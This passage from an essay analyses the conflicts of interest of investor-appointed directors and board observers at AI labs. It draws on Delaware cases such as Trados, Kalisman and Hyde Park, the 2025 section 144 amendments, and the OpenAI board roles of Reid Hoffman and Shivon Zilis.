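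In *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a stockholder seeking damages from an independent director protected by the charter must allege that this particular director was disloyal or acted in bad faith, even if entire fairness applies to the transaction. An independent director may therefore avoid trial, even though the same vote can expose another director to a ruinous claim.

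### The sale of Trados

A conflict does not prove that a director did anything wrong. The directors of Trados, a translation software company, won in court even though their board was one of the most conflicted in the Delaware cases.

Trados raised venture capital in 2000 and hoped to go public. By 2005 four investment firms had placed directors on its board. The firms held preferred stock with a liquidation preference of $57.9 million, the sum they would receive ahead of the common stockholders if the company were sold. Revenue grew every year, but not fast enough for the investors. Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told his colleagues in 2003 that they could at best expect to get their capital back.

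In 2004 the Trados board dismissed the chief executive, hired Joseph Campbell to replace him, and adopted a bonus plan. The plan gave senior managers a percentage of any sale price above $30 million, paid before the stockholders received anything. The following summer a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The managers received $7.8 million, the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing.

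Without the bonus plan, the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million. The bonuses took all of that and about 10% of what the preferred stockholders would have received. Under the plan, the common stockholders would have received nothing unless the price exceeded $66.5 million. Marc Christen, who owned 5% of the common stock, sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going in the hope that his shares would one day be worth something.

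Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts.

| Director | Position | Why he or she was not disinterested |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Chief executive | Received $2.34m, between 23% and 47% of his wealth, and a job with SDL |
| Hummel | Founder and chief technology officer | Received $1.09m and a job with SDL |
| Gandhi | Partner at Sequoia, which appointed him | Dual fiduciary |
| Stone | Partner at Hg, which appointed her | Dual fiduciary |
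| Scanlan | Former partner at Wachovia, which appointed him | Dual fiduciary |
| Prang | Outside executive whom Sequoia appointed | Close ties to Sequoia; received $220,633 |
| Laidig | Consultant whom the investment firm Invision appointed | Christen did not challenge him |

Scanlan had left Wachovia before the sale but stayed on the Trados board with his old firm's permission. Laster took this as a sign that Scanlan was still loyal to the firm. Prang and Laidig were outsiders, each chosen by an investor. Prang had worked with Sequoia for years, had invested in its funds, and ran another company that it backed. Laidig did occasional consulting for Invision and sat on the boards of two other companies it had invested in. Because nobody challenged Laidig, the case does not settle whether his ties would have disqualified him.

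Preferred and common stockholders can want different things, even though both gain from a higher price. Laster explained the difference with an example from law professors Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried. A start-up's investors have a liquidation preference of $50 million. In a year, the company is equally likely to be worth $90 million or nothing. A buyer offers $45 million today.

| | Investors receive | Common stockholders receive |
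|---|---|---|
| Sell today | $45m | $0 |
| Wait a year (average) | $25m | $20m |

The company is worth $45 million on average either way, but selling now moves $20 million from the common stockholders to the investors. A fund's wider business also gives it a reason to sell. Gandhi testified that his time was his scarcest resource and that he preferred to spend it on something new, which might become another Google. Trados was growing and could probably have avoided bankruptcy, but it was a distraction for Sequoia.

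Gandhi denied that venture investors had any conflict with common stockholders. Laster did not believe that directors with so much financial experience had failed to see one. The directors never discussed the common stockholders' interests separately, set up a committee to protect them, paid for an independent opinion on the price, or made the sale conditional on the common stockholders' approval. Laster concluded that the process was unfair.

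The directors won on the question of price. Their expert valued Trados at only $51.9 million, even assuming that it stayed independent and carried out its ambitious business plan successfully. That was less than the $57.9 million preference, which was also growing by an 8% annual dividend that Trados owed but had not paid. Laster concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its owners lost nothing by going unpaid and the directors had not breached their duty.

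The Trados directors won eight years after the sale, following a five-day trial. Their win also depended on which claim Christen brought. Laster thought the directors would have had difficulty defending the bonus plan, but Christen had not sought damages for it, probably because there was little money to recover. Directors of a young AI lab might find it harder to win as the Trados directors did. If the lab had even a small chance of becoming worth many times its investors' preference, its common stock would have some value in a bad year. Directors who sold the lab for only the amount of the preference would then have deprived the common stockholders of that value.

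### What happened in fifty sales

Trados is a single case, and its common stockholders were unusually weak. In *Corporate Governance and the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, Fried (2007) noted that people often assumed venture investors received everything their contracts promised, but that he and Broughman knew of no study that had checked. They collected records of Silicon Valley company sales by hand. An early version of their paper, *Deviations from Contractual Priority in the Sale of VC-Back Firms*, dates those sales to 2003 and 2004, not long before Trados was sold.

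Venuto reports that in eleven of the sample's fifty company sales, or 22%, the investors gave up part of their preference so that common stockholders would receive something. Venuto also reports renegotiation in thirteen of the companies' seventy-eight financing rounds. Broughman and Fried (2009), in *Renegotiation of cash flow rights in the sale of VC-backed firms*, found that these concessions were usually small. Investors were more likely to make them when the common stockholders had the power to hold up the sale.

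One source of such power is the law under which a company incorporates. California generally requires the common stockholders to approve a merger in a separate vote. Delaware does not, so investors with a majority of all the votes can approve a sale even if every common stockholder objects. At Trados the preferred stockholders had such a majority.

The study does not show that appointed directors were disloyal, because investors who insist on their preference are asking for what the company promised them, and a board has to honour its contracts. It does suggest that common stockholders received more than their contractual share because they could obstruct a sale, rather than because directors sympathised with them. The sample is small, at fifty sales after a technology crash, and it leaves out companies that were not sold. Venuto thought, from experience, that sales often fell through because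 the two sides could not agree on a new division of the money. The figures also cannot show how many of the fifty companies would have done better to stay independent, which was the question in *Trados*.

A later study by Broughman and Fried helps explain how investors win support for a sale. In 45% of the sales to other companies that they examined, investors gave founders, executives or other common stockholders something extra to support the deal, worth 9% of the price on average. Open coercion was rare. The Trados bonus plan was a more generous example, at 13% of the price. Counting the seats that investors fill can therefore understate their control of a board. Investment firms had appointed five of the seven Trados directors, but the other two, Campbell and Hummel, also had good reason to vote for the sale.

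### Section 144 since 2025

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers transactions in which directors have an interest. From 1967, it mainly determined whether a conflict alone made such a transaction voidable, and judges could still review the directors' conduct separately. The legislature rewrote the section in March 2025, amid concern that companies would leave Delaware.

Under the new version of the Delaware Code, a court cannot block a transaction or award damages against a director because of a director's conflict of interest if any one of three conditions is met. The first is that the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence. The second is that the disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote. The third is that the transaction is fair. Stricter conditions apply to deals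 with a controlling stockholder.

The section defines a disinterested director much as the courts had. She must not be a party to the transaction, have a material interest in it, or have a material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. If an interested investor designated, nominated or voted for her, that fact "shall not, of itself, be evidence" that she has a conflict. A note on the amendments on Mondaq says this is not a major change from earlier cases. *Trados* fits that view because Laster relied on the appointed directors' jobs, investments and past dealings rather than their appointment alone. Because of the words "of itself", a judge can still consider the appointment together with other evidence, such as a series of board seats from the same investor.

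The change is greater for listed companies. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) points out that judges used to decide for themselves whether a listed company's director was disinterested. Now, if the board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, a court must presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A stockholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption.

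The presumption has an odd result for an appointed director because it concerns independence from the company and any controlling stockholder. A partner in a fund with a 2% stake could easily meet that standard, even though her tie to the fund is what matters in a deal between the fund and the company. Her job at the fund would be strong evidence against the presumption, but a stockholder challenging the deal would have to find and plead the details.

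If most of a board is conflicted, the board must use a committee of at least two directors whom it has determined to be disinterested. Approval by the remaining directors alone is not enough. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) advise boards to make a specific finding about each committee member. If one member is later found to have had a conflict, they think that alone should not undo the protection. Laidig was the only disinterested director at Trados, so under today's rule the board would have needed another before it could use a committee. Laster thought in 2013 that a properly run committee might have been enough to earn the business judgment rule's protection.

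Section 144 fits contracts better than it fits decisions about safety. It clearly covers a supply agreement between a lab and a director's employer. Releasing a model to the public is not a deal with that employer, even if the employer will profit, so a court might well apply the older case law instead.

Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the new version soon after it became law. He had sued over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder. According to Mondaq, he argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in such cases and had eliminated stockholders' existing claims. The Court of Chancery referred both questions to Delaware's Supreme Court.

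The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025 and ruled unanimously against Rutledge, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state. *Open for Business* dates the decision to 27 February 2026. The court rejected both of Rutledge's constitutional arguments, according to Reed Smith. The new rules therefore apply even to older transactions, unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025. The ruling does not settle how strong a director's tie to an investor must be before it counts as material.

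### Reid Hoffman's overlapping positions

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, held positions at four organisations with interests in AI. He had invested in OpenAI and advised it since its founding in 2015, and later sat on its nonprofit board. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn. He was a partner at the venture firm Greylock. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which developed a rival to ChatGPT and, according to Fortune (2023), began inside Greylock.

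Microsoft had not appointed Hoffman to OpenAI's board, but that would not have made him disinterested. He was a Microsoft director when the company made its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 and when it announced a far larger one in January 2023. OpenAI's board owed its duties to a charity rather than to stockholders, so the Delaware merger cases apply to it only by analogy. Applied that way, the tests would have produced different results for different decisions.

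| Decision before OpenAI's board | Hoffman's tie | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or a cloud contract from Microsoft | Director of Microsoft | Conflicted as a dual fiduciary |
| Prices for start-ups that use OpenAI's models | Partner at Greylock, which funded some of them | Conflicted if the savings mattered to Greylock |
| Launch of a product that competes with Inflection's | Co-founder of Inflection | Conflicted through his stake and his duties |
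| Choice of an auditor | None | Disinterested |

Hoffman announced on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board. Malay Mail (2023) reported that companies Greylock had invested in, such as the presentation software maker Tome, were paying for OpenAI's tools. Hoffman said leaving could prevent problems for both OpenAI and those companies. NECN quoted his worry that his seat on a charity's board might appear to give some businesses an advantage.

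Hoffman also said that OpenAI and its board had always monitored his involvement for conflicts, according to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*. This general assurance comes from the person with the conflict and does not establish whether he recused himself when the board discussed Microsoft's money, and under *Cinerama* much can depend on what a director discloses to colleagues.

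Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account of Hoffman's departure. People familiar with the matter said that Sam Altman, then OpenAI's chief executive, had insisted that he leave because of Inflection, and that Hoffman had been unhappy about it. The conflict was real on either account. But disinterested directors, not the chief executive, should decide whether a conflict requires a director to leave, because a chief executive has a stake in who sits on the board that can dismiss him.

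Hoffman remained a director of Microsoft after he left OpenAI's board. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded Inflection with Hoffman, and most of Inflection's staff. Reuters reported that Microsoft would also pay Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, but under Delaware's tests Hoffman's ties to both companies would have given him a conflict in any vote on the deal. Because he was only one director, a fully informed board with a disinterested majority could still have approved it with little risk.

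### Opportunity waivers

Hoffman's role in founding Inflection raises a separate problem. Under the corporate opportunity doctrine, a director who finds a business opportunity in her company's line of work may have to offer it to the company before taking it herself. In the leading Delaware case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a candy manufacturer acquired control of Pepsi-Cola for himself, using his company's money and staff. The court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to the company.

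The corporate opportunity doctrine is awkward for venture investors. A fund partner may sit on six boards and hear from hundreds of start-ups a year. If two of her companies could each use the same invention, she cannot offer it to both first, and her fund will want to invest in it as well. Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporation law has let a company use its charter or a board decision to give up its claim in advance to specified opportunities or classes of opportunities. Funds often ask for such a waiver when they invest.

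Suppose a lab has waived its claim to investments in start-ups that make coding tools, and a director's fund buys 20% of one. The lab cannot complain that she took the opportunity. A year later, the lab's board votes on whether to launch its own coding tool, which would take customers from the start-up. The waiver does not cover that vote. She still owes the lab undivided loyalty, and the fund's investment now gives her a conflict of interest.

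A waiver covers even less of a strategic backer's conflict. A cloud company with a director on a lab's board may want permission to build competing models, and a waiver can give it some security. But the company mostly wants the lab to buy more computing power, stay off rival clouds and release models that attract customers, none of which involves new opportunities.

### Recusal

The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal. The director tells the board about her interest, returns any papers on the matter or does not receive them, and leaves before the discussion starts. The remaining directors decide, and the secretary records her absence in the minutes. Leaving only for the vote is a much weaker safeguard, because by then she may have persuaded the others.

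Delaware law does not require a conflicted director to recuse herself. Under section 144, she counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of directors needed for a valid meeting. She may also take part and vote, and the transaction keeps the section's protection provided the disinterested directors know the facts and a majority of them approve. English law is stricter by default. A director must declare her interest in a transaction to the board, and under the model rules that many private companies adopt, she generally cannot vote on it.

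Recusal works best for a single contract, but even then it doesn't fully remove the conflict. Mint reported in April 2026 that Altman had recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he was one of the largest investors. But he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees avoided an online channel for discussing the investment because they feared their comments would end up in court.

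OpenAI turned the investment down, so recusal may have done some good. But OpenAI agreed to an option on a very large amount of Helion's electricity, and Helion cited that contract when it sought money from others. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive rather than an investor's appointee, but an appointed director could also promote a deal despite recusing herself from the vote, by suggesting it to the staff or raising it with the chief executive long beforehand.

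A strategic backer's interests may also overlap with too much of a lab's business for recusal to work. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, told Fortune that recusal was unlikely to resolve conflicts over AI, because AI now affects every part of a company's operations and strategy. She was talking about technology companies in general, and the overlap is greater at an AI lab.

Suppose a lab's board makes forty decisions a year, and one director works for the lab's cloud supplier. Three of the decisions concern the supplier's own contracts. Another twenty-five, on subjects such as training budgets, release dates, prices and talks with rival clouds, affect the supplier's profits less directly. The remaining twelve concern matters like audits and office leases. If she recuses herself from only the three contract decisions, she still votes on the twenty-five others that affect her employer's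 profits. If she recuses herself from all twenty-eight, she takes part in 30% of the board's decisions, and the lab has in effect lost a director.

The supplier could instead appoint someone who neither works for it nor depends on it, such as the retired engineer. It would lose some influence, but the engineer could vote on nearly everything. If it insists on its own employee, the conflict will last as long as the employee holds both positions. Altman gave up his seat on Helion's board in March 2026, when OpenAI and Helion began to explore working together on a large scale. He said it had become difficult to be on both boards.

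## What an appointed director may tell the investor

Recusal keeps a director out of a vote, but it does not stop her from passing on what she learns in other board meetings. Suppose a lab wants to buy $4 billion of computing power from the cloud company that employs one of its directors. A rival supplier has offered the same capacity for $3.6 billion but can't deliver it for a year, and the lab needs it now. The cloud company knows about the lower offer but not the delay, and would match the price to keep the business. The director recuses herself from the purchase and may vote loyally on everything else, but she hears about the delay when the board discusses training plans and mentions it to a colleague at work. The cloud company then holds its price, and the lab pays an extra $400 million.

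Most leaks are less damaging and harder to condemn. A venture partner normally tells her colleagues how the companies on whose boards she sits are doing, because the fund has to decide whether to invest more in them. The law has to distinguish this routine reporting from disclosures that breach her duty of loyalty to the company.

### What Delaware lets a director see and share

In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013) repeated earlier judges' description of a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered". Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans, a hotel company, and a founder of OTK, its largest stockholder. In March 2013 OTK announced it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then secretly prepared a deal to transfer a Miami Beach hotel and other assets to an investment group that one of them controlled. When Kalisman asked what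 was going on, the company's lawyers told him there was no deal. Days later they sent him nearly 400 pages of documents for a vote the next afternoon.

Kalisman voted no and sued. Morgans refused to show him the legal advice its board had received, citing attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court. Laster ordered Morgans to hand over most of it. Delaware law treats all the directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers, so a majority cannot withhold the lawyers' advice from another director. Morgans feared that Kalisman would misuse the documents, but Laster wanted concrete evidence of that and said the company could sue Kalisman if he did.

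Morgans also objected that Kalisman would share what he learned with OTK. Laster answered that when everyone understands that a director represents the stockholder who designated him, the stockholder "is generally entitled to the same information as the director". Laster did not have to apply this presumption, because Kalisman had promised to keep the privileged documents from OTK. Cal Corporate Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) noted that the presumption seemed to conflict with a 1993 opinion by William Allen, who then headed the same court.

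Ten years later, Laster (2023) applied the presumption to a venture firm in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*. Ira Weiss was a partner at the firm and managed two funds that together owned about 15% of FairX, a futures exchange. Holders of FairX's preferred stock had chosen him as one of its three directors. When Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offered $330 million for FairX, Weiss wanted to hire a banker and look for other buyers. The other two directors shut him out of the talks, and a group of preferred stockholders removed him.

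After the sale, the funds asked the court to value their shares, and FairX tried to withhold legal advice given while Weiss was on the board. Laster ruled for the funds, writing that Weiss had only one brain and could not avoid using what he learned as a director when he managed the funds. But a director who shares information with an investor can be liable for breach of duty if she lets the investor use it for an improper purpose.

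*Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (Fioravanti, 2024) sets out limits to the presumption. Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that had bought the cancer-testing firm Grail in defiance of European regulators. In 2023 Illumina's stockholders elected one of Icahn's nominees, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company. Teno passed privileged documents to Icahn, whose funds used them in a lawsuit against other Illumina directors. The judge struck from the complaint the passages based on those documents.

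Fioravanti found that earlier cases had allowed sharing when the stockholder had the power to choose the director, through a contract or its own votes, or when the director controlled the stockholder or owed it fiduciary duties. Icahn's funds had nominated Teno but needed other stockholders' votes to elect him, and Teno was only an employee. He had also accepted a code of conduct that barred him from giving confidential information to others. Fioravanti left open the possibility that other circumstances might justify sharing. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*.

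A fund's senior partner, who can act on a secret herself, is freer to share it than a junior employee who cannot. A court can order the employee not to report to his boss, but it can't order the partner to forget what she knows when she makes decisions for the fund.

Razavi would have had a good argument on both grounds before Anthropic's listing. Now that investors can no longer fill her seat, she would have to rely mainly on her position at Spark and on whatever her agreements with Anthropic allow.

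Spark might not want to hear everything Razavi learns as a director. Laster and Zeberkiewicz argued in their 2015 article that an investor who receives a company's secrets from the director it appointed becomes an insider under Delaware's limits on trading. Federal law also restricts trading on important unpublished information. If Razavi told Spark about a serious safety problem before Anthropic announced it, Spark could not safely sell any of its roughly $9 billion stake until the news was public.

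### How a board can keep information from a director

In *Hyde Park*, Laster listed three ways for a company to keep legal advice from an appointed director and her investor. It can agree on limits with them in advance, usually in a confidentiality agreement. The board can openly form a committee that excludes her and can hire its own lawyers. Or the company can tell her that their interests now conflict on a particular subject, so that she knows its lawyers no longer act for her on that subject. Secretly leaving her out of meetings does not keep the advice from her, and both Morgans and FairX failed when they tried it.

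Privilege covers only legal advice. A lab has to rely mostly on confidentiality terms and committees to protect other information, such as chip orders and safety tests, which does not become privileged just because the board discusses it. The confidentiality terms can specify who at the fund may receive information about the lab and how they may use it. It is less certain how far a contract can restrict a director's own access. In *Kalisman*, Laster said the courts had not fully decided how such agreements fit with duties that a director cannot sign away.

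In the cloud example, the lab could have assigned the purchase to a committee of disinterested directors before it compared any offers. But the director learned about the delay in a discussion of training plans, which a purchasing committee would not normally handle. To keep such information from her, the committee would also have to take over training schedules, budgets and release dates. The lab would then in effect lose a director, as it would if she recused herself from all those matters.

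### English and New Zealand law

In English law, by contrast, a company's confidential information belongs to the company, and an investor has no right to it merely because it appointed a director. Section 175 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to avoid conflicts of interest, including those that arise from exploiting company information. A director therefore needs permission to share it from the constitution, a shareholders' agreement or the board. Venture investors in Britain commonly write this permission into their contracts, so their directors may end up sharing about as much as American ones do. The main difference is that a Delaware company that has let an investor choose a director has to ask for secrecy instead of having it by default.

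New Zealand takes a middle position. Under section 145 of its Companies Act 1993, a director may pass information to a person whose interests she represents unless the board forbids it, and the company must record that person's name in its register of interests. This seems a sensible rule for a lab because the other directors at least learn who is receiving its confidential information.

### Evidence of leaks

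Leaks rarely come to light, so there is little evidence about how often they happen. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (Coffee, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs of them in stock prices. It studied 475 agreements, made between 2000 and 2015, in which listed American companies gave board seats to activist investors. Most of these investors were hedge funds that had bought stock to press for changes.

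Listed companies must report many important events on a form called an 8-K, generally within four business days. Coffee and colleagues measured leakage, the share of a stock's movement over the days up to and including the filing that came before the filing day. If a stock cost $10 five days before the filing, $11 the day before and $12 on the day, leakage was about 50%.

They compared leakage in the 120 days before and after the new director gained access to the boardroom, excluding the three weeks on either side so that news of the agreement itself would not count. They then compared the change with that at similar companies in the same industry. The article's summary gives an increase of 25 to 27 percentage points, but the main regression gives a much smaller one.

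| Companies | Increase in leakage, in percentage points | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5 | Yes |
| Investor was a hedge fund | 9.9 | Yes |
| Investor was another kind of activist | −2.3 | No |
| New directors included an employee of the investor | 7.6 | Yes |
| New directors did not include an employee | 7.3 | No |
| No rule on sharing information | 11.1 | Yes |
| Rule on sharing information | 6.3 | No |

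The study therefore gives better evidence that leakage rose than of how much it rose. In this regression, the estimates for boards with and without a fund employee are almost identical, although Coffee and colleagues attributed the leaks to fund employees. The difference between agreements with and without a confidentiality rule is larger, but it could still be due to chance.

Traders might also pay more attention to a company once an activist joins its board, and so predict its news better without any tip. Coffee and colleagues partly answered this by showing that trading in options (contracts that pay off if a stock moves by a certain date) also rose, and that it concentrated on announcements with no scheduled date. Timing such a trade is difficult without inside knowledge. The researchers did not identify the traders or claim that any particular trade was illegal.

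The study offers little direct evidence about AI labs. A private lab has no daily stock price, and a venture fund that holds its shares for years has less use for a tip than a hedge fund does. A leak to a supplier or competitor could cost the lab hundreds of millions of dollars without ever affecting a stock price. The findings are more relevant to a listed lab like Anthropic, where early news of a delayed model could be worth a great deal to traders.

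In *What Happens When an Activist Goes on the Board?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Coffee and Mitts proposed that a fund's director should share confidential information only if she reasonably believes that adequate protections against leaks are in place. Douglas Chia, commenting on their post, wanted a stricter rule that would require all the other directors to consent and the recipient to sign a confidentiality agreement with the company. He saw no reason why one stockholder should have privileged access merely because its candidate had won a seat. Laster and Zeberkiewicz had warned, however, that a complete ban would make a director who also manages a fund breach her duty to the fund by withholding information it needed.

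### Shivon Zilis and OpenAI

These rules all depend on the company knowing whom a director might be talking to. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who advised OpenAI, was on its board from 2020 to 2023. According to Fortune (2026), she is also an executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and has four children with him, two of them born in 2021 while she was a director. Musk co-founded OpenAI and funded it in its early years, but nobody has shown that he had a right to appoint her.

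Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. Zilis, then an adviser to OpenAI rather than a director, texted him to ask whether he wanted her to "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start distancing herself. KEYT reported that she also asked for guidance on how to do right by him. Musk told her to stay close and mentioned plans to move several of OpenAI's staff to Tesla, according to Particle's news digest *Shivon Zilis Confirms Musk's 2020 Sperm Offer*.

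The text became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. Zilis testified on 6 May. She explained the message by saying that Musk and OpenAI were going through a "weird half-breakup" at the time, but cross-examination revealed that she had not remembered this at her earlier deposition, according to TechYes' *Musk altman trial shivon zilis testimony*. Particle reported that she described herself as a bridge between Musk and OpenAI's leaders and denied passing him confidential board information.

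OpenAI also alleged that Zilis knew, while she was still a director, that Musk was planning a competitor. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that she told a friend by text that she had to resign because of Musk's "effort". If the allegation is true, her silence toward OpenAI was a problem, as well as anything she might have told Musk. A director who knows that someone close to her is about to compete with the company should at least stay out of discussions of its strategy, and may have to resign if she cannot tell the board why.

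Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had deceived him, breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. None of these claims required the jury to decide whether Zilis had breached her own duties, so the trial produced no ruling on her loyalty. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers used her messages to attack Musk's credibility and to argue that she had kept him informed after he left.

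The 2018 text is good evidence that Zilis felt loyal to Musk and was willing to keep him informed. It does not show that she gave him anything confidential, and she sent it about two years before she had a director's duties. Her obligations to OpenAI as an adviser would have depended largely on her agreement with it.

If she did pass on board papers after 2020, neither of the grounds in *deSouza* would clearly have covered her. OpenAI's parent was a charity without stockholders, Musk had no known right to choose her, and working for one of his companies would not have been enough. So a director whom no outsider appointed can have stronger ties to an outsider than many appointed directors have to their investors, but less right to share information. A lab that asks its directors only who nominated them would miss such ties, so it would also have to ask about employers, families and close business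 partners.

### When the secret is a safety warning

The most valuable secrets at an AI lab are probably what its next model can do, how the model performed in safety tests, when the lab will release it and how many chips the lab has ordered. A competitor that learned the release date could bring its own launch forward and cut its own tests short. A supplier that knew how badly the lab needed chips could charge more. An investor that is both a supplier and a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic, could use all four secrets. Sharing such information between competitors may also break antitrust law.

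Whether a director may share safety results is harder to judge, because keeping them secret can also do harm. Suppose tests show that a new model can break into widely used software, but the chief executive still wants to release it in two weeks. A director who is a partner at an investing fund thinks her colleagues are ignoring the danger and wants to tell her fund.

The director has a reasonable case for warning the fund. It may employ people who understand computer security and can check whether she is right. It can also press the chief executive to wait, or refuse to invest more. If an early release would expose the lab to ruinous lawsuits, warning the fund serves the company, and under Delaware's presumption she may well be free to do so.

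The fund has a financial interest in the release, so it might tell the director to stop objecting, or it might sell its shares. Each additional person who knows what the model can do makes it more likely that the details reach someone who would misuse them. The lab's safety staff may also become less frank with the board if they expect their reports to reach investors. The board can hire outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, so the fund's expertise is a weak reason to share the details with it. If a cloud company that runs the model needs to protect its own systems, the lab can warn that company's security team directly.

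It seems wrong for the director to take her warning to the fund unless the lab has agreed to it. She should first go to the other directors and the board's safety committee, and ask them to record her objection in the minutes. If they still ignore her, a public authority that can investigate has a much better claim to the information than an investor does.

The law gives a director limited protection if she discloses confidential information to warn about a dangerous model. Fioravanti said his ruling should not rule out every disclosure of privileged information, and gave the example of a director who discovers a possible crime and feels compelled to contact the police, but releasing a dangerous model may not be a crime. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but a venture partner on the board is not an employee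 of the lab. Resigning would not free her from confidentiality, although she could say publicly, without disclosing the test results, that she had opposed the release.

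## What a board observer owes

An investor's representative who attends as a board observer may hear the same safety warning as a director, but she cannot vote on the release. She generally owes the company only what she or her employer has promised it in a contract.

Blomkvist and Redor note in *How do investors react to the appointment of board observers?* that observers typically join the board's discussions. Their right to do so and their access to meetings and papers depend on an agreement, usually one the company signs when it raises money. A director has a legal right to almost everything the board sees, but an observer whose contract omits committee papers cannot demand them.

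Business Law Today's *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* (2014) traces directors' duties to trust law, which holds people to high standards when they manage property for someone else. An observer manages nothing, so attending meetings should not be enough to make her a fiduciary. A Delaware director's duty of loyalty also requires her to keep the company's secrets. An observer has no duty of loyalty, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Board Observer* (2025) points out, so her obligation to keep secrets comes mainly from her contract.

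A third kind of person, whom English lawyers call a shadow director, tells the board what to do without having a seat or a contract.

| | Director | Board observer | Shadow director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the position | Election or appointment | Contract with the company | The board's habit of obeying |
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Duty of loyalty to the company | Yes | Only if a contract adds one | Largely the same as a director's |
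| Right to board papers | By law | By contract | None |
| How it ends | Stockholders can vote her out | As the contract provides | The board stops obeying |

### When an observer becomes a shadow director

Section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to following. In *The Impact Observer*, the law professors Packin and Alon-Beck (2026) explain that English courts do not require outright orders, and that influence can be enough if the board routinely follows it. Professional advisers are exempt while they only advise. If the company becomes insolvent, a shadow director may have to compensate its creditors for letting it keep trading when it had no hope of recovery.

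Delaware has no equivalent label, but its courts impose fiduciary duties on an outsider who actually controls the company. Since 2025, an investor without a majority of the votes counts as a controlling stockholder under section 144 only if it has at least a third of them and real managerial power. An observer seat alone therefore will not make a small investor a controller.

Hard bargaining does not normally make someone a shadow director either. In *Buzzle Operations v Apple Computer Australia* (2011), Apple had put heavy pressure on a company that owed it money. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that Apple was not a shadow director, because the company's board still decided its strategy. Suppose a cloud company refused to supply more chips until a lab agreed to release a model early. By the same reasoning, if the lab's directors agreed because they needed the chips, the decision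 would still be theirs. The cloud company's observer could get what her employer wanted without taking on any new duty to the lab.

### *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals*

The leading American decision on observers is *Obasi Investment Ltd. v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2019), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Tibet Pharmaceuticals controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines. Hayden Zou, an early investor in Tibet, told a banker, L. McCarthy Downs, about the company, and the two worked together to take it public. As placement agent, Downs's bank found buyers for the shares. In return, it could name two non-voting observers to Tibet's board, and it chose Zou and Downs.

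Tibet's registration statement, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares, took effect in late 2010. It mentioned a long-term loan but did not disclose that Yunnan had defaulted and was under a judgment to repay within 60 days. The Chinese government then froze Yunnan's assets, which Tibet also did not disclose. Tibet offered the public three million shares at $5.50 each, or $16.5 million in total. After a state bank auctioned Yunnan's assets, Nasdaq halted trading and the share price collapsed.

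The buyers sued Zou and Downs, among others, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 makes certain people liable for errors and omissions in a registration statement even if they did not mean to deceive anyone. These people include directors and anyone the statement names, with their consent, as "performing similar functions". Tibet had warned buyers that its observers might "significantly influence" the board despite having no vote. The trial judge thought a jury should decide whether this made the observers similar to directors.

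The appeals court disagreed, by two votes to one. Judge Thomas Hardiman held that the comparison depends on the formal powers and responsibilities that the registration statement describes. He found three differences:

- Zou and Downs could not vote, so they lacked a director's most basic power.
- They represented the bank, and "their loyalties aren't with Tibet's shareholders".
- Stockholders could not vote them out. Their role would end automatically once the new investors held less than 5% of the shares, or the share price stayed at $24 or more for 15 trading days.

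Hardiman compared the observers to an investment analyst with good access to a company's directors. The analyst might persuade the directors of something important, but nobody would consider him a director.

Judge Robert Cowen, dissenting, thought influence was a form of power. He pointed out that an observer who persuades the directors can change the result, while a director can vote and still lose. Tibet had agreed to pay its observers as much as its independent directors.

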